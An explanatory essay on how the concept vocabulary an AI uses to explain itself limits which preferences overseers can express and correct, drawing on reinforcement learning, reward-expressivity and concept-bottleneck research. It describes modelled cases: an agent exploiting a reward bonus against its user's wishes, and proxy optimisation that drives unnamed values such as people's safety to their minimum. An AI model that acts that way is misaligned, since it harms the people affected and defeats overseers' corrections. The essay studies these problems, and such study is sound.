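# When the vocabulary an AI uses to explain itself limits what overseers can correct

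## What is an explanation vocabulary, and how do people correct an AI through it?

An explanation vocabulary is the set of concepts in which an AI system explains its behaviour to people. A concept, in this sense, is a property that people can name and that a system can judge present or absent, such as "the door is open" or "the cup is full". Most modern AI systems compute with learned numbers that mean nothing to the people who use them. Designers who want people to be able to question such a system often attach a list of concepts to it. The system gives its reasons in terms of the list, and a person who dislikes those reasons replies in the same terms. That person is an overseer, meaning anyone who judges a system's behaviour and tries to change it, and the reply is a correction. (Corrections need not be verbal. Pushing a robot's arm away from a vase counts too.)

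The weakness is that the list may leave out something that matters to the people who will want to correct the system, because somebody has to write the list, usually before those people have used the system.

*Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents* (Soni, Thakur and colleagues, 2022) uses a seven-by-seven grid in the style of the game Minecraft, where an agent has to drop a ladder at a target. The agent can either pick up planks and make a ladder at a crafting station, or go into a storage area, take a broken ladder and repair it at the same station. The user wants it to stay out of the storage area but cannot read the agent's encoding of the grid, so they need a concept to express this preference. Suppose the vocabulary contains only has_planks, has_broken_ladder, has_ladder and ladder_at_docker (the docker is the target), with no concept for the storage area. The paper's system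 goes on to learn the missing concept from its user, but this example stops before that step.

### The loop, with a ladder

The agent learns by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to train a system to score well on a reward function, a rule that assigns points to outcomes. Soni and colleagues set the rewards so that the agent would go against the user's wish. It earns 1 point for reaching the goal, loses 0.0045 for every step, and earns another 2 points for picking up the broken ladder. They added the 2-point bonus so that an agent left to itself would choose the storage area and any later improvement could be credited to their method. The bonus offsets the penalty for about 444 steps, which is more than any sensible detour would take on a grid of 49 squares. The trained agent went against the user's wish on every map.

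Now the user asks why the agent didn't just use the planks. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) shows how a system can answer that kind of question. Each concept first needs a grounding, a link from its name to the system's internal data. The paper uses a classifier for each concept, a small trained model that takes in the state of a game and returns yes or no. Running all the classifiers on a state gives its description, the list of vocabulary concepts that are true there. While the agent carries the broken ladder, the state's description contains has_broken_ladder. When the agent walks into the storage area empty-handed, the description is empty, as it is on an ordinary square.

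The system then compares its own plan with the one the user had in mind. If the user's plan would fail, the system looks for a missing precondition. It starts with every concept that was absent when the action failed, samples other states in which the same action works, and eliminates any concept that was also absent in one of those states. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, one such explanation is that moving left failed because "skull not on left" was false. If the user's plan would work but cost more, the system searches for concepts that account for the higher cost and reports the lowest cost it has seen for the action when those concepts hold. In the paper's illustration, attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500.

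The ladder agent's answer would be of the cost kind: the planks would do, but using them means giving up 2 points for has_broken_ladder.

This explanation is correct. But the user objects to the place where the broken ladders lie, not to the ladders themselves. The user can reply only with the same four concepts, and the nearest is has_broken_ladder, so the user asks the agent to avoid that. The system changes the reward function, say by deducting 2 points in every state where the concept is true, the penalty Soni and colleagues use for things to avoid. The first deduction cancels the bonus, and the agent loses 2 more points for each further step until the repair. After retraining, the agent goes for the planks, and the user may well believe that the correction worked. On a later map, the shortest way to the planks crosses the storage area, and the agent walks straight across because nothing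 in its reward function concerns the floor.

The user was limited by the system's hypothesis space, which is the set of objectives a learning system can consider when it interprets human input. The term also applies to systems that don't use words. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a person who pushes a robot arm down because they want it to carry cups close to the table. The robot considers a parameterized family of cost functions, none of which includes distance to the table. It can treat the push as evidence for one of these functions, but it can never infer the person's real objective. A fixed vocabulary creates the same problem if the system considers only objectives stated in that vocabulary's concepts.

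When the vocabulary includes the right concept, this kind of correction can work very well, even on a physical robot. In *ConceptTree*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a robot choose its next skill by running concept values through a decision tree, which is a branching series of threshold tests. (The design is related to the concept bottleneck model, which predicts concepts first and bases its decision on them.) In one example, the robot was heating bread that was already in the microwave, and it chose to open the door when it should have closed it. The path through the tree showed that the value for "bread inside microwave" was 0.555, when the test required more than 0.578. The researchers set the value to 1 and the tree returned "close", with no retraining. This is a single example, and they don't report how often such corrections succeed.

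The error there was in a grounding, so the overseer had a value to change. The list of concepts, however, was set in advance. A language model proposed concepts for each task from eight permitted types, under instructions to invent no other types and to keep to what a single image can show. The researchers then reviewed the proposals by hand. An overseer who thought the bread was getting too hot would presumably have found no concept to adjust, since temperature rarely shows in a photograph. Wen and colleagues list the predefined concept set among the method's limitations.

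### Why give a machine a human vocabulary?

Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) made the general case for interfaces of this kind in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*. Their group at Arizona State University also produced the ladder world and the *Montezuma* explanations, so much of the work supporting the argument comes from the group that made it.

Kambhampati and colleagues argue that people should be able to advise AI systems and hear their reasons through symbols, even if the systems don't use symbols internally. Researchers have debated for decades whether machines need symbols to reason. People could instead learn to read a machine's internal representations, but the paper calls this "a rather poor way" to design our own future. The two sides could also exchange raw data, such as images with highlighted regions, video clips and recordings of movement.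 The paper objects that this puts a mental load on people, which may be why humans developed symbolic language. The symbols must already mean something to the person. Abstractions that a machine forms for its own efficiency won't work, because there is little reason to expect them to match human ones. The paper proposes adding a symbolic channel and keeping the others.

There is some evidence for this on the explanation side. Sreedharan and colleagues had graduate students play a box-pushing puzzle with a hidden rule: no box would move until the player had turned on a switch. After each illegal move, one group read which precondition was missing. The other group saw a saliency map, a picture highlighting the parts of the screen an AI player would attend to, which always included the switch. The 23 students who read the missing precondition finished in about 44 seconds on average, and the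 25 who saw the map took about 134. The gap is large, but naming the missing precondition nearly gives away the solution, and the explanation could name it only because the relevant concept was on the list.

The 2021 paper warns that this will often not be so. The original concept list would "in most cases, be incomplete", so a system has to allow for the possibility that it holds only part of the vocabulary a person might use. The groundings will also be noisy. The puzzle study shows how a list can have gaps even when it starts with users. Sreedharan and colleagues asked players of two versions of the game which concepts mattered. Six players of one version named 25 concepts, and seven players of the other named 38. The researchers kept 18 and 32 of them, respectively, based on how often each appeared in the game. This is a reasonable way to get enough training examples, but it removes rare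 concepts, which an overseer may care about a great deal.

### Correcting without words

If lists of concepts are so leaky, why not do without them? Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that people can train an agent by comparing what it does. A person watches two clips of the agent, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A neural network learns a reward function from the choices, on the assumption that

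P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)),

where R_A is the predicted reward summed over clip A. The agent trains on the predicted reward, produces new behaviour, and the person compares again. The experiments with human judges took several hundred to several thousand comparisons per task, or between 30 minutes and 5 hours of somebody's time. The method suits behaviour that people can recognise but not demonstrate. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, and few people could have specified one in words.

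The ladder user could also do this, without needing a concept, by watching one clip of the agent crossing the storage area and one of it walking round, and choosing the second. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that this is possible in theory but call it "wildly cumbersome" for preferences that a person could simply state. Soni and colleagues add that the user would have to give feedback on the entire task, including making the ladder, when they only wanted to rule out one patch of floor.

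This reply is plausible, but it rests more on argument than on measurement. The ladder experiments compared Soni and colleagues' system with an uncorrected agent and a reduced version of itself, but not with a learner trained on comparisons, and they used a program in place of a human user. The point about the entire task also depends on the set-up, since a designer could keep the existing reward for the ladder and use comparisons only to adjust it. The two camps disagree less than it seems. Soni and colleagues grant that comparisons are the better tool for tacit skills, and the storage area is clearly something a person can put into words. With comparisons alone, however, the user sees what the agent does but learns nothing about why.

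### The argument in 2026

Few people would now defend symbols as the main engine of AI. The case for them rests instead on people's need for them, as Kambhampati and colleagues argued five years ago. Sun (2026), in *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that richer learned models need less explicit symbolic reasoning inside, while people's memory and attention stay as limited as ever. Self-driving cars might one day coordinate at a junction without traffic lights, but pedestrians would still want them. Sun also warns that when an abstraction gives two different situations the same symbol, no amount of reasoning can recover the difference. In the ladder world, for example, an empty-handed agent gets the same description on an ordinary square as in the storage area. The agent's own encoding may still distinguish the two situations, but the overseer, who works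 through the descriptions, cannot.

*The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez et al., 2026) treats the interface as a two-way channel through which the system explains itself to the user and the user guides the system. It places interfaces on a scale from a network's raw internal representations to formal symbols with unambiguous meanings, and notes that people often have to specify these symbols by hand. One direction can also work better than the other. For example, a mathematician can give new lemmas to AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, but AlphaProof cannot explain why it proposes a particular lemma of its own.

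Explanation vocabularies may still matter for language models, even though these models produce pages of ordinary English on the way to an answer. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, doubt that this text amounts to an explanation. In their group's studies, the traces that most improved a model's accuracy were the ones people found hardest to interpret.

### Unnamed causes and unnamed preferences

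A vocabulary can lack a concept for something that drives the system's behaviour (an unnamed cause) or for something the overseer cares about (an unnamed preference). Even a competent system can leave some of the overseer's preferences unnamed, because doing a task well doesn't guarantee representing what people care about. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, make this point about robots in general and ask researchers to work explicitly on representing what people care about.

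*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) is the closest published parallel. It distinguishes concepts that humans have and machines lack from concepts that machines have and humans lack. Its example of the second kind is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised expert players and may reflect a pattern that no human had thought of. The parallel is only partial, because corrections depend on which concepts are on the list, regardless of who has them. A cause missing from the list can be an idea that no human has thought of, or it can be an everyday one. The user knows what a "storage area" is, and the images of the grid contain enough information for a classifier to detect it, but the list has no entry for it.

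In the ladder world that Soni and colleagues built, a 2-point bonus draws the agent to the broken ladder. The vocabulary has a term for this cause, has_broken_ladder, and the explanation is true. The user still cannot say what is wrong because the vocabulary has no term for their preference.

A correction can work even when the vocabulary can't explain the agent's behavior. Suppose the agent instead earns its 2 points for entering the storage area, and nothing for the broken ladder. A different user doesn't care where it walks but wants a new ladder made from planks, not a mended one. This user can express that preference as a penalty on has_broken_ladder, and the agent then builds its ladder from planks. It still goes through the storage area first to collect its points, and no explanation in these four concepts can account for that. At best the system reports that it has found no explanation,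 and at worst it credits a concept that tends to be true on the same trips.

If the first user were in the second world, one missing concept would cause both gaps, which is perhaps why they are easy to mistake for a single problem. But they need different checks. An auditor who compared the original agent's explanations with its reward function would find them all accurate and could reasonably pass the system, because the fact that matters is in the user's mind. In the altered world, a survey that asked users whether they could say everything they wanted to say would find no problem.

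## Which preferences can a given vocabulary express?

With m yes-or-no concepts there are at most 2^m descriptions, because each new concept can at most double the number of different lists. The four concepts in the ladder world give at most 16. Before it has picked anything up, however, the agent has the same empty description on dozens of different squares. Any vocabulary short enough for a person to read will crowd outcomes together like this. (An outcome can be an end state or a whole run, provided that each concept is either true or false of it.)

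A vocabulary can express a preference if we can assign a number to each description so that the better of two outcomes always has the description with the higher number, and equally good outcomes have descriptions with the same number. This is possible exactly when the overseer is indifferent between any two outcomes that share a description, provided that the set of outcomes is finite and the overseer's preference is complete (they can compare any two outcomes) and transitive (if x is at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z).

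### Why the criterion holds

If numbers assigned to descriptions can reproduce an overseer's preferences, the overseer must be indifferent between any two outcomes with the same description, because both get the same number. So if the overseer prefers one of them, no numbers assigned this way can reproduce that preference.

Conversely, suppose the overseer is indifferent between any two outcomes that share a description. Because the overseer's preferences are complete and transitive, we can sort every outcome into exactly one tier, with equally good outcomes in the same tier and better ones in higher tiers. We number the tiers 1, 2, 3 and so on from the bottom. All outcomes that share a description are in the same tier, so we give the description that tier's number. A description that fits no outcome can have any number. Comparing the numbers of two outcomes' descriptions then ranks the outcomes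 as the overseer does.

The condition comes from work on how people form preferences. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Where do preferences come from?*, take it as an axiom that a person is indifferent between two options if the properties that matter to them are the same in both. If someone choosing a cake thinks only about sweetness, a sweet healthy cake and a sweet unhealthy one are equally good to them. A person with three such properties in mind therefore has at most eight levels of preference.

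The axiom is plausible because the properties are the person's own. A companion paper, *A reason-based theory of rational choice* (Dietrich and List, 2013), gives the example of worlds with an even or an odd number of grains of sand. People who don't draw that distinction can't be moved by it. But an explanation vocabulary comes from a designer, and an overseer can still care about what it leaves out. Whether the overseer is indifferent between outcomes with the same description is therefore an empirical question that one can test on real raters.

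### Two paths with one description

As an invented illustration, suppose that a robot arm carries an open tin of paint from a shelf to a workbench. Its vocabulary has three concepts: "short" (the path is under two metres), "slow" and "level" (the tin stays upright). The overseer cares most about keeping the tin level, then about speed, then about distance, and would like to set these values:

| Concepts true of the path | Value the overseer wants |
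|---|---|
| short, slow, level | 7 for path P, below 0 for path Q |
| slow, level | 6 |
| short, level | 5 |
| level | 4 |
| short, slow | 3 |
| slow | 2 |
| short | 1 |
| none | 0 |

Suppose a robot carrying paint can take path P, which crosses empty floor, or path Q, which is just as short, slow and level but passes over a person. If the vocabulary contains only "short", "slow" and "level", the overseer can set eight ratings, one for each possible description, but P and Q share a description and must get the same rating. Rating both highly lets the robot carry paint over the person's head, and rating both badly steers it away from P, the best path in the room. Adding "passes over a person" as a fourth concept would let the overseer rate the paths differently. Adding "before noon" instead would also raise the number of possible descriptions to 16, but it wouldn't help if both paths run at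 the same time of day.

Whether a vocabulary can express a preference also depends on which outcomes can happen. If every path over a person in this workshop were also long, the existing concepts might be enough. The ladder user was in that position until a map included a short cut through the storage area to the planks. Then two runs with the same description differed in the one respect the user cared about, though neither the vocabulary nor the user's wishes had changed.

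### Spillover from penalising a description

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80% of the paths under "short, slow, level" cross empty floor and are worth +1 each to the overseer, while the other 20% pass over a person and are worth −4 each. The average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−4) = 0. If the overseer has to give the description a single value, 0 is the best least-squares fit, but it is 1 too low for the paths over empty floor and 4 too high for those over a person.

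Any penalty on the description applies to all of these paths, including the four out of five that were fine. Whether the penalty is still worthwhile depends on the alternative. If a longer route is worth 0.5, an overseer who maximises average value should penalise the short description until the robot takes the longer route, which scores half a point less per trip than a safe short path. If the longer route is worth −0.5, the same overseer should not penalise the description and should accept that one trip in five passes over a person.

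Even the average value of 0 assumes that the robot picks at random among the short paths. If paths over the person use slightly less energy, and the robot's reward function counts energy, the robot will take one of them every time, and the description will be worth −4.

### What weighted sums leave out

So far, the overseer could set a separate value for every description. With 20 concepts that would be more than a million values, so designers often use a weighted sum instead, which needs only one number per concept. The values in the paint example happen to fit this form, with 4 points for level, 2 for slow and 1 for short. A weighted sum is easy to read and edit, but it cannot express some preferences even when every relevant concept is on the list.

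Take a hospital robot that should warn people when it enters a ward, either with a light (A) or with a sound (B), but not with both, because that startles patients. Let a be 1 if the light is on and 0 if not, and b likewise for the sound. The score is

w0 + wA·a + wB·b.

Light alone scores w0 + wA and sound alone scores w0 + wB, which add up to 2w0 + wA + wB. No warning scores w0 and both together score w0 + wA + wB, which add up to the same total. But if light alone and sound alone each scored higher than both of the unwanted options, their total would have to be larger, so no weights can express this preference. Separate values for the four descriptions can express it, with 1 for light alone or sound alone and 0 for neither or both, and so can a decision tree that tests A and then B. A designer can also keep the weighted sum and add "both" as a third concept, with weights of 1, 1 and −2,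 but somebody has to know which combinations to add.

The vocabulary also can't express a milder preference, where the overseer only wants to rule out using both warnings and is indifferent among the other three options. For those three to tie, wA and wB must both be 0, but then using both ties with them as well. The overseer can rank "both" last by penalising the light and the sound separately, but the robot then scores highest by giving no warning.

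In a weighted sum, each concept adds the same amount whatever else is true. Dietrich and List call this kind of weighing separable. They do not require it of people in general, because the effect of one property may depend on others.

### When the interface permits only some edits

An interface may let overseers express even fewer preferences. Suppose that every description starts with the same score and the only edit is "avoid this concept", which deducts a fixed penalty wherever the concept is true. With three concepts, there are eight possible choices of what to avoid, so overseers can produce at most eight rankings. Three concepts also give eight possible descriptions, which can be ranked in 545,835 ways if ties are allowed.

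Because penalties only subtract, a description in which no concept is true always ranks first or ties for first. The paint overseer wants the tin level but can't ask for that through this interface, even though "level" is in the vocabulary. They could penalize "tilted" if the designer had listed that word instead. An overseer who minds slowness only on short paths can't express that preference either, since the penalty on "slow" also applies to long paths. Someone who checked only the vocabulary would miss these gaps, because it contains all the necessary words.

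### Preferences about the order of events

The *Montezuma* explanations relied on classifiers that each took a single game state as input. Standard reinforcement learning is similarly restricted, because its reward function is usually Markov, meaning that it scores the current step (the state, the action and perhaps the next state) regardless of what happened before. The agent's total reward is the sum of these scores, often discounted so that later steps count for less.

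Suppose the hospital robot mops a kitchen and a toilet, and the staff insist on the kitchen first. Both orders contain the same two steps, so without discounting they earn the same total reward. With discounting, a designer can make the kitchen-first order earn more by giving the kitchen the larger reward.

That trick doesn't always work. Suppose the robot may enter a ward by the east or west door but must leave by the same door, and its state inside the ward doesn't record which door it used. There are two good runs (in east, out east; in west, out west) and two bad ones (in east, out west; in west, out east). Together, the good runs contain the same four steps as the bad runs, at the same points in time. The two pairs therefore earn the same total whatever the discount, so the good runs can't both earn more than the bad ones. This is the same contradiction as in the light and sound example,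 with moments in time in place of concepts.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove the general result with a case of this kind. In an environment with two states and two actions, the designer wants the agent to take a different action in each state. Two policies (rules that pick an action for each state) do this, but any Markov reward function that makes both optimal also makes the two unacceptable policies optimal. Another of their examples is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the state records only the agent's position.

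Some of these failures are harmless, as when two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. But not all of them are contrived, since failures also appeared when Abel and colleagues drew sets of acceptable policies at random. They drew 200 sets for each setting, in small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets. The share they could express tended to fall as the policies within a set became less alike, although the researchers warn that such trends may be specific to their environments.

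For a finite, fully known environment, an algorithm based on linear programming either finds a reward function that captures a task or shows that none exists. Its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, provided that rewards can be any number. If rewards can take only a limited set of values, the problem becomes NP-hard, which means that no fast general method is known. A fixed set of penalties can therefore also make it harder to work out what an overseer is able to ask for. Some tasks can be expressed in each of several environments even though no single reward function works in all of them, so a check in one environment doesn't settle the question for others.

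The obvious fix is to give the system a memory. With the concept "came in by the east door", each matching exit has its own description, so the overseer can reward it. A weighted sum still can't express that reward, because matching doors is another either-or pattern. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) likewise attributes the limit to the requirement that the reward be Markov in the environment's original state space. Abel and colleagues left history-based rewards for later work, partly because long histories make them hard to learn. According to *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), three other papers give necessary and sufficient conditions for particular kinds of reward to express particular kinds of task.

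### What an omission costs

The criterion identifies forced ties but doesn't measure how much harm they do. A tie may do little harm if the system breaks it at random, but a great deal if something pushes the system towards the worse option. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a model in which such a push is always present.

In their model, the state of the world consists of L attributes, which are quantities rather than yes-or-no concepts. A human's utility and the cost of the state both rise continuously with every attribute. The cost has a ceiling, so attributes compete for limited resources. Each attribute has a lower bound. The human gives a robot a proxy, an objective that rises with some attributes and leaves out at least one. The robot then changes the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

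The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to no more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy that the system optimizes. Utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. The same happens with every other pair of attributes, and each pair ends in a net loss of utility.

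If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy must be at its lower bound. Otherwise the robot could reduce one of them slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher.

That need not be a disaster. For utility to become arbitrarily low, the model needs two further conditions:

- For any level of utility u, the states that are affordable and worth at least u form a compact set. Roughly, anyone who keeps moving the world in one direction eventually reaches states that are either unaffordable or worth less than u. Diminishing returns can produce this, when the utility gained per unit of cost shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows (the proof adds some technical assumptions).
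- The lower bound of an omitted attribute is low enough.

If both conditions hold, optimising any proxy that leaves out an attribute eventually pushes utility below u, however low u is. This is true for any method of optimisation.

### Where the assumptions may fail

If there is a lower bound on how far each valued attribute can fall, optimising an incomplete objective can still increase utility. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, shows this with a world that contains only happiness (x) and beauty (y). Utility is x + y, neither can fall below 0, and the feasible states satisfy 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. A robot told to maximise happiness alone ends at about x = 4.25 and y = 0, so utility is about 4.25. This is a loss if the world started at (3, 3), where utility was 6, but a slight gain if it started at (2, 2), where utility was 4.

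Neth also points out that the compactness condition excludes any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. Many people would accept such a limit, and some decision theorists want one for independent reasons. His alternative condition is that some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and that every feasible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than today. If that is true, optimising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they are now, though not without limit. This result seems more useful to an overseer, who can ask whether the condition holds for a particular omission. It plainly holds for people's safety in the workshop. Like the original theorem, the result doesn't show how soon the harm would arrive.

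The model also assumes that the robot can trade any attribute against any other. Real systems choose actions, and an action usually affects many attributes. A path that keeps paint off the floor may also tend to keep it off people, so such links can protect an attribute that nobody named. They are probably less reliable with a more capable system, which has more ways to raise one attribute without raising the other.

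Naming every attribute would not guarantee safety either. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, consider objectives that rise with everything people care about but weigh the trade-offs differently than people do. In their example, a restaurant's AI system has an objective that rises with both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but may still be highest where satisfaction is completely sacrificed. They prove that for any state in which no attribute can rise without another falling, however little people value it, some objective of this kind leads to that state or to one that is no better for people. The theorem shows that harmful objectives exist, but not how likely training is to produce one.

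### Updating the objective, and what that requires

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to make the robot hold constant every attribute the proxy omits. A suitable proxy then tracks utility exactly, but they concede that it is hard to hold a large and unknown set of attributes constant.

The other remedy is to let the human check the world at regular intervals and either send a new objective or switch the robot off. This doesn't help if the robot may destroy any amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain, in which case the best policy is to switch it off at once. The analysis therefore assumes an efficient robot, which gives up an omitted attribute only to gain something in the proxy. The human builds the proxy from the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of cost, so that near the current state, any gain in the proxy is also a gain in utility.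 At each check, the human picks a new set. If the checks are frequent enough relative to the robot's speed, utility keeps rising until the proxy's attributes and the best omitted one yield equal returns. Combining the two remedies, with a proxy made up of the attributes that yield the most and the least, leads to the best feasible state.

The model limits how many attributes the human can name at once but not which ones, so the human can add an omitted attribute in a later revision. An overseer with a fixed vocabulary can't do this for attributes the vocabulary doesn't cover. If it has no concept for people below the robot's path, the overseer can never add that attribute to the objective, however often they revise it. Neth raises a similar objection about measurement. The procedure requires people to measure every attribute and how much each contributes to utility, but they used a proxy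 because they couldn't measure these things.

Neth's own, less demanding suggestion is that people optimise the best proxy they have, watch whether things are getting better or worse overall, and stop when they get worse. An overseer can do this without having a word for what has gone wrong, as long as the system allows itself to be switched off. But stopping the robot doesn't specify which paths it should avoid, and things may have got worse from the first step.

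## How much does a missing concept limit corrections in practice?

Most measurements of how much a missing concept limits corrections come from image classifiers, because each image has a right answer to compare the system's decision with. These measurements apply to preferences only by analogy. Correcting a classifier changes one decision but not its objective, and the missing concept is something the right answer depends on, not necessarily something an overseer cares about. Still, an overseer is in a similar position to someone correcting a classifier, because both can change only the values of concepts on the list.

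### How a concept intervention works

A concept bottleneck model makes a decision in two steps. One network predicts a value for each concept from the input, and a second, usually simpler, model computes the decision from those values alone. Researchers had built such models by 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon overtook them in accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea by giving one layer of an ordinary network exactly one unit per concept and training each unit to match its concept. Its models graded arthritis in knee x-rays from 10 concepts, such as bone spurs, and identified 200 bird species from 112 concepts, such as wing colour.

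In a concept intervention, an overseer replaces a predicted concept value with the correct one, and the model recomputes its decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model grades a knee from 0 to 3 as

0.5 + 1.2 × narrowing + 0.8 × spur,

where each concept has a value between 0 and 1. It predicts 0.9 for a narrowed joint and 0.1 for a spur, so the grade is 0.5 + 1.08 + 0.08 = 1.66. A radiologist who can see a spur sets that value to 1, and the grade rises to 2.38. Nothing is retrained, and the next x-ray starts afresh. If the radiologist were worried about a fracture instead, this model would offer them no value to change.

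Koh and colleagues used labels from the dataset as corrections instead of having a radiologist make them. Correcting two of the ten x-ray concepts cut the root-mean-square error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. But correcting one version of the model made it slightly worse. They had trained that version mainly to get the grade right, and its concept values no longer matched the concepts well.

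### Robots with unfamiliar feet

With real images, the effect of a missing concept is hard to measure because nobody has the complete list of relevant concepts. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by inventing a task and writing its rule. A model sorts small pictures of cartoon robots into Glorps and Drents. A robot gets 6 points each for a closed mouth, a round body, a round head, antennae and triangular ears, and 8 for pointy feet. It loses 3 for knees and 2 for elbows. Robots with more than 16.5 points are Glorps and the rest are Drents, apart from a little randomness near the threshold.

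A robot with a round head and antennae but none of the other features scores 12 points if its feet are flat, which makes it a Drent, and 20 if they are pointy, which makes it a Glorp.

The feet come in ten shapes, five pointy and five flat. The training pictures contained only six of these, while the test pictures contained all ten equally often. So 40% of the test robots had foot shapes the model had never seen.

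The researchers trained models on five concept lists:

- The full list has seven concepts from the rule, including "pointy feet".
- The incomplete list has the twelve concepts that annotators might write down after looking at the training pictures. It replaces "pointy feet" with a separate concept for each of the six shapes seen there.
- The machine-labelled list has the same twelve concepts, but CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, decides which are present in each picture.
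- A language model wrote the fourth list.
- The fifth consists of single words that CLIP ranked.

Corrections came from three sources: the true values, a simulated expert who is right about each concept 80% of the time, and a language model given a larger version of the picture. The researchers corrected only the robots for which new values had a reasonable chance of changing the decision. The table gives the bottleneck model's accuracy before correction and after every concept was corrected on those robots.

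| Concept list | No corrections | True values | Simulated expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 84.5% | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| Incomplete | 77.6% | 85.7% | 80.5% | 80.3% |
| Machine-labelled | 71.9% | 53.6% | 52.3% | 53.3% |
| Written by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% | 55.4% | 41.1% |
| Single words | 74.2% | 68.4% | 58.7% | 49.9% |

An ordinary network, trained on the same pictures without concepts, reaches 88% accuracy. With the full list of concepts, the bottleneck model starts below that, and corrections raise it to 4 points above. A single correction per robot is enough to reach 91.8%. With the incomplete list, corrections raise accuracy by 8 points, about as much as with the full list, but even with every value correct the model remains about 2 points behind the ordinary network.

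The limit on accuracy after correction comes from robots with unfamiliar feet. After full correction, the model with the incomplete list of concepts is right on 92% of the robots whose foot shapes it had seen in training, but only 77% of the others. With the full list, the figures are 93% and 91%. All six foot concepts on the incomplete list are false both for a robot with L-shaped feet, which are flat, and for one with three-sided feet, which are pointy. Those values are correct, so the overseer has nothing to fix. As with the two paint-carrying paths, one description covers two outcomes that need different treatment.

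The published rule makes it possible to work out how well anyone could do without knowing whether the feet are pointy. Given the other six concepts on the full list, and with every combination of features equally common, the best possible guess is right about 77% of the time. The corrected model is therefore already doing as well as its vocabulary allows on these robots. (The full list has a small gap of its own, since it leaves out elbows. Its ceiling works out at about 93%, which the corrected model nearly reaches.)

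A missing concept lowers overall accuracy more when more cases depend on it. Skirzyński and colleagues chose the 40% share of robots with unfamiliar feet. If that share were 10% and the two success rates stayed the same, overall accuracy would look respectable, at about 90.5%, but the model would still be wrong about nearly a quarter of the robots with unfamiliar feet.

### Which corrections count

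The simulated expert and the language model each gave the right value for roughly 80% of concepts. Yet on the full and incomplete lists, the expert's corrections captured 42% of the gain that true values would have brought, while the language model's captured only 11%. Nearly all of the difference came from knees. The bottleneck model detects knees no better than chance in such small pictures, so knees are the concept it most often needs corrected, and the language model's answers about them were also guesses. When the researchers swapped only the two sources' answers about knees, the results swapped too.

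A concept can also be on the list but have no effect on the decision. In another test, the researchers required that knees never count against a robot being a Glorp. A designer might impose this constraint because both kinds of robot can have knees, but it is wrong. The weight on knees fell to zero, so an overseer could change the value for knees without changing the decision. Training accuracy dropped only from 93.0% to 91.5%, so the model would probably have passed a routine check. But correcting every concept now added only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 before.

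### Three designs that let more information through

If the list of concepts is incomplete, a designer can let the final step also use information from the image that the concepts don't cover. Koh and colleagues suggested this in 2020, but warned that an overseer could then no longer cleanly change one concept, because the direct route from image to decision may carry information about the same concept.

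Skirzyński and colleagues tested three designs that pass on extra information. With the incomplete concept list, none of them beat the ordinary network, even when given the true value of every listed concept, and each failed for a different reason.

The concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept by a string of numbers, which leaves room for details that the concept's name doesn't cover. This helped before any correction, when the CEM was right 85.8% of the time and the plain bottleneck 77.6%. Full correction raised the CEM's accuracy to 87.6%, about level with the ordinary network. To test whether the numbers also captured the shape of unfamiliar feet, the researchers trained small classifiers to read "pointy" or "flat" from them. A classifier trained on robots with unfamiliar feet was 99% accurate on other robots of that kind. One trained on familiar feet was 30% to 90% accurate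 on unfamiliar ones, depending on the training run. The numbers therefore contained the information, but in a form that the model's final step, which had learned only from familiar feet, couldn't use.

The probabilistic model (ProbCBM) replaces its image-based representation of a corrected concept with a standard one for "present" or "absent". It learns both standard representations to fit its own concept detector. The two were nearly identical for knees, which the detector can't recognise. A correction therefore removed whatever information the image had contributed and added almost none. Accuracy on the incomplete list was 86.1% both before any correction and after full correction, but dipped to 83.3% when the researchers corrected up to three concepts.

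The energy-based model (ECBM) uses one encoding of the image both to detect concepts and, until someone makes a correction, to predict the label. When the researchers trained it without the concepts, it became about 8 points more accurate. Learning an incomplete list of concepts had apparently made the encoding less informative about the label.

### When a true value makes the decision worse

For the three automated concept lists, the bottleneck model was less accurate after corrections, even when every correction was true. On the machine-labelled list, accuracy fell from 71.9% to 53.6%, which is close to a coin toss. (The bottleneck model for these lists was a variant that learns its concepts without human labels.)

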